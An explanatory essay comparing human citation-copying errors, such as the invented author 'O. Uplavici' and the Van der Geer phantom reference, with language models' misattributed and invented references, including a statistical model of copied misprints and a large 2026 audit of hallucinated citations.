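# What human citation-copying errors reveal about language model misattribution of authorship

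## What false attribution is and how people and models produce references

False attribution means crediting a work, quotation or claim to someone who did not produce it, or to a work that does not exist. Scholars have long made this mistake by misreading, copying carelessly and misremembering. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it too. They name the wrong authors, invent papers and cite real papers for things those papers do not contain. Their errors often resemble human ones, which raises the question of how much studies of human citation errors can explain about models.

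In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava, a pathologist in Prague, published a paper in Czech titled "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"). *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* (Agaimy, 2025) describes how a Dr Kartulis summarised it for a German journal that year, left out Hlava's name, and mistook the title for the author and the subtitle, "preliminary communication", for the title. "Hlava" is also the Czech word for "head" or "title", which may have misled him. Hlava's experiments, in which he gave cats dysentery with material from human patients, became known abroad as the work of "O. Uplavici", and later writers repeated the name for fifty years. A well-known index of medical zoology added "Dr." to it. The English protozoologist Clifford Dobell, who had known of Uplavici only by hearsay, obtained a copy of the original and a translation, and in 1938 he published an obituary of Uplavici,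 who had never existed.

The model error comes from a copyright case against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In spring 2025, an expert witness for Anthropic cited an article in *The American Statistician*. The footnote, reprinted in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025), listed the authors as Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel and the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". The link beside it led to a different article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke on confidence intervals for rare events. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that she had given Claude the correct link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

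In both errors, a real article appears under a wrong title and is credited to someone who did not write it.

### Five kinds of false attribution

False attributions fall into five kinds.

- A wrong detail in a reference to a real work, or misprint. Hlava's paper runs from page 70 to page 74, so a reference that gives 70–79 contains a misprint.
- A wrong author for a real work, such as "O. Uplavici" for Hlava.
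- A work that does not exist, or phantom reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, print one that a model produced: a 2022 review of single-session mental-health treatments, credited to three real researchers who have published together but never wrote it.
- Words that the person never said, such as "Let them eat cake" from Marie Antoinette.
- A claim that the source does not make, or quotation error. An author who cited Hlava as proof that people catch dysentery from cats would commit one, since he passed the disease the other way.

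The term "quotation error" comes from medical research on citation accuracy, and it doesn't have to involve quotation marks. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls phantom references "ghost references" and quotation errors "citation unfaithfulness". Computer scientists often call all of a model's false statements "hallucinations".

Some references are hard to classify as either nonexistent or misattributed. When the Anthropic footnote was first reported, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) said the cited article seemed not to exist, because a Google search found no other mention of the title. Two days later the lawyers identified the article behind it. The footnote looks like a phantom reference if judged by its title and authors, but its link leads to a real work. A workable rule is that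 a reference belongs to a real work as long as some detail in it still identifies that work. Under this rule, the footnote refers to a real article and gives the wrong author.

The rule does not settle every case. Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal had cited him for an article he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint (a paper shared online before formal publication) he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, did not lead to the preprint. The journal later corrected the reference to point to the preprint. Before the correction, only the similar title connected the reference to the preprint, so one could call it either a badly damaged citation of a real work or a phantom reference derived from one.

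Researchers who count such errors draw the line in different places. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, reserves "hallucinated" for references that contain verifiably fabricated details and for which repeated manual searches turn up no matching publication. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, apply a much stricter test. They compare five fields with authoritative records, give each field a 1 if it agrees and a 0 if it does not, and multiply:

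score = title × authors × link × venue × year

A single 0 makes the product 0, so the reference counts as fake. The matching rules allow variant spellings of names and the usual differences between a preprint and its published version, but a plainly wrong year is enough to fail a reference. The Anthropic footnote would count as fake under this test but probably not under the narrower definition, since a search by link finds the article. Two studies can therefore report very different amounts of "hallucination" in the same bibliography. Both tests check only the reference itself, so a reference with every field correct passes even if the paper contains nothing like what the author cited it for.

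### How a scholar produces a reference

A scholar can take a reference from the original work, a database, another paper's reference list, or memory, and each method is prone to different errors.

Copying a reference from the original work is safest, but Kartulis was summarising Hlava's paper itself when he created the nonexistent author O. Uplavici. Scholars who take references from a database don't have to type them out, but they copy any errors in its records. Tay notes that Google Scholar sometimes shows the wrong year because it has merged a preprint with the published version. It also lists some works it has never located, only because other papers cite them.

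Copying from another paper's reference list takes even less effort, and a scholar can do it without ever seeing the cited work. This is how O. Uplavici stayed in the literature for half a century, and how the same wrong page number can appear in paper after paper. People who cite from memory make different mistakes, such as merging two similar papers into one or remembering a finding but attaching the wrong name to it.

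In practice, people mix these routes. Someone may remember the author, find the year in a database and copy the page numbers from a colleague's bibliography, and the printed reference won't show where each detail came from.

### How a model produces a reference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. Developers train the model on a huge body of writing, much of it from the public internet. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.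 After enough repetitions, the weights reflect the patterns of the training text. They don't contain copies of it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, though a model can still reproduce a much-repeated passage exactly.

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token that could come next, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The draw is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

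A model produces references by the same procedure. Suppose a model has just written "Hlava, J. (". In the training text, a year nearly always follows an opening like this, so nearly all the probability goes to tokens that begin a year. Whether most of it goes to 1887 depends on how often Hlava and that date appeared together in the training text. The number of times a fact or record appears there is its training frequency, which researchers often estimate from citation counts or search hits. The layout of a reference is a regular pattern that appears constantly in training text, so a model learns it well. But the contents are mostly arbitrary facts. No rule connects a surname with a page number, so a model cannot work out one from the other. As Kalai and colleagues observe, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong. The procedure is the same for an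 obscure author, and it will still produce a name and a title unless the most likely continuation is an admission of ignorance.

After training a model on next-token prediction, developers train it further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a scoring system based on human judgements or automatic checks rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages affect how readily the model abstains, meaning that it outputs "I don't know" instead of an author's name.

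Many chatbots can also look up documents or database records while they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, retrieval, as a way to draw on outside sources such as web search results or a company's internal database. The search results become part of the text from which the model predicts. If the correct author's name appears a few lines earlier, it becomes a very likely continuation, and the model will usually copy it. But the model is still predicting, and its weights still affect which name it produces.

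It is hard to measure how much models rely on their weights when they can also search for a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search enabled for references to specific papers, some famous, some obscure and some very new. The models did best on the famous papers and worst on the new ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on their weights even when they can search, since a model that relied on search alone should do equally well on all three groups. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because search engines also index new papers less completely. Rao and Callison-Burch give this explanation for a further drop between papers from 2025 and papers from 2026.

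The same doubt applies to the Anthropic footnote. Claude may have composed the authors and title from its weights and the wording of the request without opening the link, or it may have opened the page and failed to copy what was there. In the declaration, Dukanovic does not say which happened.

Some academic search tools don't let the model write references. In the design Tay describes, every retrieved passage carries an identifier. The model cites a passage by writing only its identifier, and an ordinary program checks the identifier and replaces it with the stored reference. This is similar to a scholar exporting references from a database, and it nearly rules out phantom references. Quotation errors remain possible because the model still writes the claims attributed to each source.

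### Inherited and generated errors

An inherited error is a false attribution that a person or model learned from existing text and repeats. A generated error originates with the person or model and appears in no earlier text. Kartulis generated the name O. Uplavici, and everyone who copied it from him, directly or through others, inherited the error.

You can often find out whether a person copied a false attribution or introduced it by tracing the citations back, as Dobell did. For a model, you would need to check whether the false attribution appeared anywhere in the training text. Outsiders can rarely search that text, so they usually search the web instead. A web search found no other trace of the title cited in the Anthropic footnote, so Claude very probably generated it.

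Models can both repeat errors from their training text and produce new ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that training text contains many factual errors and that models reproduce some of them. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that a model trained on error-free text will still produce errors if it matches the statistics of that text well. Removing every false reference from the training text would therefore eliminate only the inherited errors.

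Models may inherit some phantom references from human ones, but how many is an open question. Tay doubts that there are many, because any single human error is too small a part of the training text to have much influence. He knows of no study that has tested this. Retrieval is the likelier source. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that did not exist, it replied that the paper was real and gave as evidence a web page that cited it. The error came from text that the model looked up while answering, so accurate information in its weights might not have prevented it.

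### Three senses in which a mechanism may carry over

The claim that models make "the same mistakes as people" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that human and machine citation errors look alike. This is the easiest claim to check, because it only requires comparing two references, but it is also the weakest. Naddaf and Quill quote Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, who says that human and machine errors "can often overlap". Readers cannot tell from a wrong year or a broken DOI in a published paper whether a person or a model introduced it.

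Likening models' citation errors to people's can mean claiming that the errors have the same cause. Showing this requires a prediction that holds for both people and models. If slight acquaintance with a work leads both to garble its details, both should make fewer errors with better-known works. If copying is the cause, the identical wrong string should recur, and we should be able to find the text it came from. Errors with a shared cause need not look alike, since a half-remembered paper might lead a person to misstate the year and a model to write a whole new title.

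Comparing human and model errors can also mean that the same remedy works for both, even if their causes differ. Looking a reference up in a reliable database will expose a typing error as well as an identifier that a model made up. Similar causes can also need different remedies. An editor can ask a scholar to read a paper before citing it, but a developer has to supply retrieval or change the training to get the equivalent from a model.

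O. Uplavici and the Anthropic footnote look alike, but their causes have little in common. The first came from a misread Czech title that others copied, while a language model produced the second by predicting tokens. Dobell exposed the Uplavici error by getting hold of the original paper and reading it, but reading the original did not expose the error in the Anthropic case. The expert witness reviewed the article before the filing, and the lawyers, by Dukanovic's account, clicked the link, confirmed that the article supported the claim and even corrected the volume and page numbers. None of them noticed the wrong title and authors because they were reading to see whether the article supported the testimony. To catch the error, someone had to compare the names in the footnote with those on the article's first page.

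## Copied misprints and what they show about citing without checking

People who write references without a language model also get details of real works wrong, though usually in smaller ways than the Anthropic footnote did. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references from one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery and found errors in 29 (27%). Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, put the share of erroneous citations in physics at 5–10%. The two fields may differ less than these figures suggest, because most of the errors in the surgery journal were in authors' names. Only four were in the year, volume or first page, or about 4 per 100 references.

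A single wrong page number is weak evidence of how the citing author worked. But if two papers give the same wrong page number, one author probably copied it from the other's paper, or both copied it from a third.

### Counting identical misprints

Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used repeated misprints to estimate how often scientists copy references. Their paper *Read before you cite!*, from late 2002, examined citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless (*Journal of Physics C*, volume 6, page 1181). The Institute for Scientific Information's citation database listed about 4,300 citations of the paper, and 196 of them had a wrong volume, page or year. If all the citers had made their own mistakes, nearly all the misprints should have been different, but there were only 45 distinct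 ones, and the most common appeared 78 times.

The simplest estimate treats the first appearance of each misprint as an honest slip and every later one as a copy. Call the number of distinct misprints D and the total number T. Then T − D = 151 citers copied, and the other 45 may have consulted the original. If R is the share of citers who consulted it,

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This estimate has two weaknesses. Some of the 45 may have been copying too, and mistyped what they copied. The sample also includes only people whose references were wrong, who may not be typical. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, avoid both problems by counting how often misprints were copied. On average, each distinct misprint produced 151/45 ≈ 3.4 copies, including copies of copies. A citer who doesn't check can't tell a misprinted reference from a correct one, so correct references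 should also produce about 3.4 copies each. With 3.4 copies for every reference taken from the original paper, the references taken from the original make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 0.23, of all citations. This matches the earlier estimate but also covers people who cited the paper correctly.

### The model step by step

The full model adds citations one at a time. Each new citer comes across the paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen paper that already cites it. With probability R the citer consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference from the list. In both cases the citer adds a new misprint with probability M. The probability of copying a reference without adding an error is therefore

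α = (1 − R)(1 − M)

Let N be the number of citations so far and N₁ the number of misprints that have appeared exactly once. A new misprint raises N₁ by one. A faithful copy of a misprint that had appeared only once lowers it by one, since that misprint has now appeared twice. On average,

dN₁/dN = M − αN₁/N

More generally, let N_K be the number of misprints that have appeared K times. Each of them sits in K reference lists, so a new citer is K times as likely to come across it as a misprint that appeared once. For K greater than 1,

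dN_K/dN = α[(K − 1)N_(K−1) − K·N_K]/N

In the long run every N_K grows in proportion to N, so dN_K/dN can be replaced by N_K/N. Solving the equations then gives

N_(K+1)/N_K = K/(K + 1 + 1/α)

and for large K this becomes a power law:

N_K ∝ 1/K^γ, where γ = 1 + 1/α

Most misprints appear once or twice and a few appear dozens of times, because a common misprint gives later citers more chances to copy it. The Kosterlitz–Thouless misprints roughly follow this pattern, but fitting a curve to them is a poor way to measure R. Simkin and Roychowdhury report in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* that the best fit for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper has α = 1.05, which would make R negative and is impossible because α is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

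They use the total number of misprints instead. It rises whenever someone makes a new misprint or copies an old one:

dT/dN = M + αT/N

In the long run this gives T/N = M/(R + M − RM). New misprints arise with probability M, so D = NM. Combining the two removes M:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

With N = 4,301, this is (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) ≈ 0.22.

One more correction is needed because 4,301 citations are not the long run. The earliest citers had few misprints to copy, so the share of misprinted citations was still rising. If the process starts from one correct citation,

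T/N = (M/x)(1 − 1/N^x), where x = R + M − RM

Solving this numerically gives R ≈ 0.17. Under the model, about five in six people who cited Kosterlitz and Thouless copied the reference.

### Twelve papers, and two much larger cases

The 2005 study, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, repeated the count for twelve well-known physics papers. Together they had 17,879 citations, of which 914, or 5%, contained misprints, and 248 of the misprints were distinct. Five of the papers show how widely the results vary:

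| Cited paper | Citations | Misprinted | Distinct | D/T | R from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Bak and Tang 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Wilson 1969 | 1,291 | 61 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Feigenbaum 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The last column comes from simulating the model a million times at each of ten values of R and counting the runs that produced the observed number of misprints. If all twelve papers share the same R, its median is 18%, and it is below 34% with 95% probability.

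To test whether the twelve papers share the same R, Simkin and Roychowdhury checked where each paper's misprint total fell among the totals simulated at R = 0.2. They found nothing inconsistent with a single value. But with only twelve papers, the test could easily miss real differences between them, because the simulated totals vary so much. Wilson's 1974 paper has 263 misprints, more than the 239 that the model predicts on average if nobody consulted the original, yet almost 5% of the simulations at R = 0.2 produced 263 or more.

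Larger samples suggest such differences exist. Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, compared the two most cited papers in the world, both on laboratory methods for proteins. Lowry's 1951 paper had about 348,000 citations, of which 1,678 gave a wrong volume or first page, in 649 distinct versions. Laemmli's 1970 paper had about 224,000 citations when Liang and Zhong collected its errors, of which 16,622 were wrong, in 559 versions. The ratio of distinct to total misprints (D/T) is therefore 0.39 for Lowry and 0.03 for Laemmli. Laemmli's ratio is hard to explain with the model, which even with R = 0 predicts only about 6,800 misprints on average for a paper with that many citations and distinct errors. An early misprint can spread unusually far by luck, but something other than random copying probably multiplied Laemmli's errors.

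The low values of R also apply only to heavily cited papers. People are more likely to discover a little-cited paper directly than through someone else's references. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) calculate that about four in ten citers of a paper with ten citations consulted it, and that the average for the journal *Physical Review D* is about a third. They had earlier discovered that journal's misprints by accident, when 5,735 of the more than 24,000 papers they had reported working with turned out to be misprinted citations of real ones. These misprints had collected 17,382 citations, an average of about three each.

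### Copying a reference and reading the paper

The press treated the result as a finding about whether scientists read the papers they cite. Ball (2002), in *Paper trail reveals references go unread by citing authors*, reported in *Nature* that scientists had read the original for only 22–23% of their citations. Muir (2002), in *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, wrote in *New Scientist* that most scientists don't bother to read what they cite.

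*Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), called it a fallacy to infer from a copied misprint that the person citing a paper had not read it. Its author had often read a paper one day and looked up the bibliographic details somewhere else on another, so a typo copied from that other source would not show whether he had read the paper.

Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated the objection that people who copied a reference might still have read the paper. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone with the paper in hand had little reason to copy. Anyone who tried to find the paper using a misprinted reference would also probably have noticed the mistake. They defined "reader" generously, as anyone who took the reference from a trusted source such as the paper itself or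 a well-used database. In 2005 they conceded that nobody could rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the paper, but they kept calling them "non-readers" because they considered that the simplest explanation.

The first argument is weak for anyone who read a paper months earlier and no longer had it at hand. The second applies only to people who used the misprinted reference to find the paper. Even careful readers can miss an error. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a statistics quiz question from a 1986 book that gives 18 degrees of freedom instead of the correct 38. Four later publications reprinted the question almost word for word, including the error, though their authors had plainly read it.

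Other evidence on reading is thin. The same post cites a survey in which more than three quarters of authors admitted to reading only parts of papers they cited. ORI's *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a US government newsletter item on research integrity, quotes a physicist who had studied citation statistics and estimated that 50% of citers read the original, rather than 20%. It gives neither his name nor his reasoning. In *Copied citations give impact factors a boost* (Clarke, 2003), the bibliometrics expert Anthony van Raan agrees that copying is rife but thinks researchers copy selectively, and from papers they have read.

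R is best understood as the share of citers who took the citation details from a reliable source. As a measure of how many citers read the paper, it can be too low, because some who copied the citation had also read the paper. It can also be too high, because someone who exports a database record without opening the paper counts as a reader.

A commenter in Slashdot's *Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite* objected on different grounds that careful people probably both read what they cite and type it correctly, so misprinted references would over-represent careless people. This is a good objection to the first, simple estimate, but it weakens the model much less. In the model, D/T depends on how often later citers pass a misprint on and hardly at all on who first made it, and careful and careless citers are equally likely to come across one.

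### Identical misprints without copying from others

The inference also fails if identical misprints arise in some other way. Critics suggested three.

People may make the same slip independently. In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating a misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That was far too low, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit number wrong. They later found that about two thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as one wrong, missing or extra digit, or two adjacent digits swapped. A typical reference can be miscopied in over fifty of these ways. If each were equally likely, the most common Kosterlitz–Thouless misprint would have appeared about four times, but it appeared 78 times. Chance could explain this only if that one slip made up four in ten of all misprints, which Simkin and Roychowdhury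 consider extremely unlikely.

However, some errors seem especially easy to make. The most cited paper in the *Physical Review* journals starts on page A1133, and *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* reports that 123 of its 3,227 citations omit the letter. For the second most cited paper, 120 of 2,640 citations do. The similar rates, about 4%, suggest that people or software tend to drop an odd-looking letter, though copying could also explain them if authors usually copied the two references together.

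The database can also introduce errors. In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post named after the paper it criticised, Stegmann (2002) examined the misprint that appeared 78 times, which gave page 118 instead of 1181. Of five citing papers he could check, two contained the error and three had the correct page, which the database had changed. Simkin and Roychowdhury then compared 88 misprinted database entries with the original articles and found that 16 (18%) were correct in the articles. They dismissed this as tolerable noise. The share may be higher for the most common misprint, because a database that cuts off a digit will repeat the same error.

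Finally, authors copy misprints from their own earlier papers. Liang and Zhong found thirteen papers from 1999 to 2007 that all shared an author and all placed Lowry's article in volume 261 on page 6300. For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 39 repeats in papers that shared an author with another paper containing the same misprint. Excluding these repeats reduces T to 157 and raises D/T from 0.23 to 0.29.

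If the database had caused all 78 appearances of page 118, D/T would be 44/118, or 0.37. Also removing the 39 self-copied repeats would raise it to 44/79, or 0.56, if none of them were among those 78. This is an extreme case, because two of Stegmann's five papers really did contain the error. There is strong evidence that copying is widespread, but not that the rate is exactly 80%.

Wrong words are better evidence of copying than wrong digits, because neither chance nor a truncated database field is likely to produce the same wrong title twice. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal published "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results". A 2012 editorial on psychology's crisis of confidence cited it as "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and according to Mindwise, 21 other papers then repeated the wrong title exactly. In an older study that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, a well-known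 book had misquoted the title of a paper, and 34 of the 148 papers that cited both works (23%) made the same mistake. That is well below their own estimate of how common copying is. They suggest that many of the other papers had copied a correct version from somewhere else.

### Reference managers and DOIs

Authors typed most of these references by hand. Today they can import records into a reference manager such as EndNote or Zotero. Pasting references instead of retyping them introduces fewer new misprints but preserves the old ones. If all copiers paste, so that only people who consult the original can introduce misprints, the model gives T = NM and D = NMR, and the simple estimate D/T becomes exact.

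Citation accuracy may have improved. Redner reports that the *Physical Review* journals cut their error rate significantly by cross-checking references when authors submit papers. Most citations of Lowry and Laemmli with errors in both the volume and page numbers are from the 1980s and 1990s, although Liang and Zhong found one from as late as 2017.

In *An analysis of citing and referencing habits across all scholarly disciplines*, dos Santos, Peroni and Mucheroni (2022) examined 729 articles from 147 journals. They concluded that the possible causes of citation errors had increased since a similar survey in 1989, even though about 53% of publishers recommended reference managers. One cause is the variety of citation styles, since nearly half the journals used their own. But the study did not measure how often volumes and pages were wrong, so its results don't show that misprints have become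 more common.

*The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) cites a study that found errors in 38% of the DOIs in a sample of cited references from the Web of Science database. Most of the errors were in the prefix, often an extra "DOI". *Identifying and correcting invalid citations due to DOI errors in Crossref data* (2021) found that a few publishers accounted for most of the invalid citations it examined in Crossref, where publishers register their DOIs. Faulty software can put the same error into thousands of references, so a shared wrong DOI is weaker evidence that authors copied from each other than a shared wrong title.

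### Whether language models inherit misprints

A scholar who copies a reference reproduces it as it appears in one reference list, while a language model's prediction depends on how common each version of the reference was across its training text.

Suppose a model had learned the proportions in the 4,301 Kosterlitz–Thouless citations exactly as the database recorded them. It would give the misprinted page number, 118, a probability of 78/4,301, or 1.8%. If the model sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would produce the misprint as often as someone copying from a randomly chosen reference list. If it always gave the most probable answer, it would never produce the misprint, because correct references outnumber this misprint by more than fifty to one.

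A model would therefore reliably inherit a misprint only if the wrong version appeared in its training data often enough to be learned and more often than the correct one, which should be rare. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models barely reproduced the co-authors and journals of papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and still made mistakes in volumes, issues and years for papers with over 10,000. A paper needs to be famous before a model learns its details, and by then the correct details usually far outnumber any one misprint. There are exceptions, such as "O. Uplavici". A model that uses retrieval may also copy a misprint from a single document it looks up, as people do.

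No study appears to have shown a model reproducing a known bibliographic misprint. The nearest test used fabricated references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models 50 passages from published papers in which they had previously found a fabricated reference, and asked for the missing reference. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the fabricated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched. This fits the argument about frequency, since a fabricated reference may appear in only one paper, but it doesn't show what models do with a misprint that appears in hundreds of papers.

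Models' errors in references to real papers also don't look like copied misprints. When a reference had the title and a working identifier of a real paper, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was correct in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the rest.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe what may be an inherited misprint. Google's Gemini gave the right details for a well-known paper from NeurIPS 2012, a machine-learning conference, except that the page range was off by exactly nine pages. They suggest that the model had learned the paper's length but not its position in the volume. But if the paper was the one on AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, Gemini may have repeated a page range that people had already printed many times. Some reference lists give that paper's pages as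 1097–1105 and others as 1106–1114, which are also nine pages apart.

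## References to papers that do not exist

People also cite papers that nobody wrote, and did so before language models existed. The best-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", attributed to J. Van der Geer and two co-authors and supposedly published in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. By 2017 nearly 400 papers had cited it.

### The Van der Geer paper

Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, found a reference to a paper from 2000 in an Elsevier journal's guidelines for authors. It listed a name like that of his former colleague John van de Geer, so he looked for the paper, but neither it nor the journal it was supposedly published in existed. An Italian journal had almost the same name, but it only started in 2002. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) explains that Elsevier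 had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs.

Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management, investigated why anyone would cite the phantom paper. In October 2017 she counted 398 citations to it in the Web of Science. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, and nearly two thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series for which conference organisers choose the papers. She was able to open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited it. It came first in the reference list in six of them and last in three, as if someone had left it there by accident.

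Harzing found the explanation in a conference's submission template, which was still online. The template laid out a whole article, from title to references, with Van der Geer as the sample journal reference. Authors had to replace the sample text with their own. Harzing suspects that some didn't understand this, and that others kept the sample as a guide and forgot to delete it. Two of the papers she opened also contained the template's sample book and book chapter references, which someone copying a single reference from another paper is unlikely to have picked up. Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake.

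Leftover template text is a less complete explanation for the phantom citations in about 40 papers in established journals. Some of these papers cite the phantom to support claims about semiconductors, blood pressure or cancer drug resistance. Harzing guesses that numbered references hid the mistake, perhaps with help from a bug in typesetting software. In a numbered system the text contains only a number, so a sample reference left at the top of the list seems to support whatever claim the author marked with a 1. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found eight more journal articles that cited the phantom for an unrelated claim, and in six of them it was number 1. By then the phantom had more than 500 citations.

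The case shows that the reasoning used for misprints needs care. Papers that share an identical error probably have a common source, but that source need not be another paper's reference list. Hundreds of authors could repeat Van der Geer without copying from one another, because they all started from the same template or one derived from it. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* reports that the citing authors it contacted all blamed some kind of mistake. One thought he had confused two similar references.

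Other phantom references did spread by copying. A reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article describes an unpublished poster from 1999 that an influential PhD thesis on music information retrieval cited as a paper. Hundreds of later works repeated the citation, misspelling one author, David Perrott, as Perot, Perrot or Parrot, and giving a key duration in the findings as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds. The poster's authors published a proper article in 2008. Other phantom references begin with faulty memory, such as those to a much-cited paper that the computer scientist Gerard Salton never wrote.

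### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the titles in 111 million references and tracked the share they couldn't find. The references came from 2.5 million papers posted or published since 2020 in four archives. Three hold mainly preprints: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv for biology; and SSRN for the social sciences. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the team used a 10% sample of it.

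The team first compared each title with the records of two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic works, and corrected titles that software had extracted wrongly. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

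A small, steady share of references had failed these checks even before ChatGPT. Most were real works that the databases lacked or references with garbled formatting. Zhao and colleagues treated this share as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as invented. In simplified form, they fitted

U = α + ε_t + γ + error

where U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, and γ adjusts for the journal or other venue that the reference names. The term ε_t is the change in the probability of a failed match between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and month t. If papers in month t contain R_t references, the estimated number of inventions is

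N_t = R_t × ε_t

The last month of data was August 2025.

| Archive | Papers | References | Invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 8,140 for PubMed Central must refer to the full archive, because the sample contains only about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is roughly 700. Adding up the months of 2025, with the growth curve extended to December, gives 146,932 invented references for the year.

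The method estimates how many references are invented, but not which ones. To check it, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the method's estimates fell within the margin of error of the students' results in all four archives.

It is harder to prove that language models caused the excess, but the evidence is consistent with it. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references rises with the estimated use of language models in abstracts (r = 0.44). The share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. You would expect this pattern if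 many authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking them, but not if a few fraudsters were making up whole bibliographies.

The audit distinguishes phantom references from misattributed ones by title alone. It would count the Anthropic footnote as a phantom, despite its working link to a real article, but would accept a real title with invented authors.

Existing checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that the rate of invented references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so the invented references they stop are mostly in papers they reject for other reasons. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched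 references into their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* notes that arXiv has since introduced penalties.

### Whom the inventions credit

Many invented references name people who do not exist. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the names in arXiv references to researchers who had worked on topics close to the citing paper's, and failed more often for invented references than for real ones. The researchers they could link to invented references were disproportionately prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in a matched sample of real references from the same month and field. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names.

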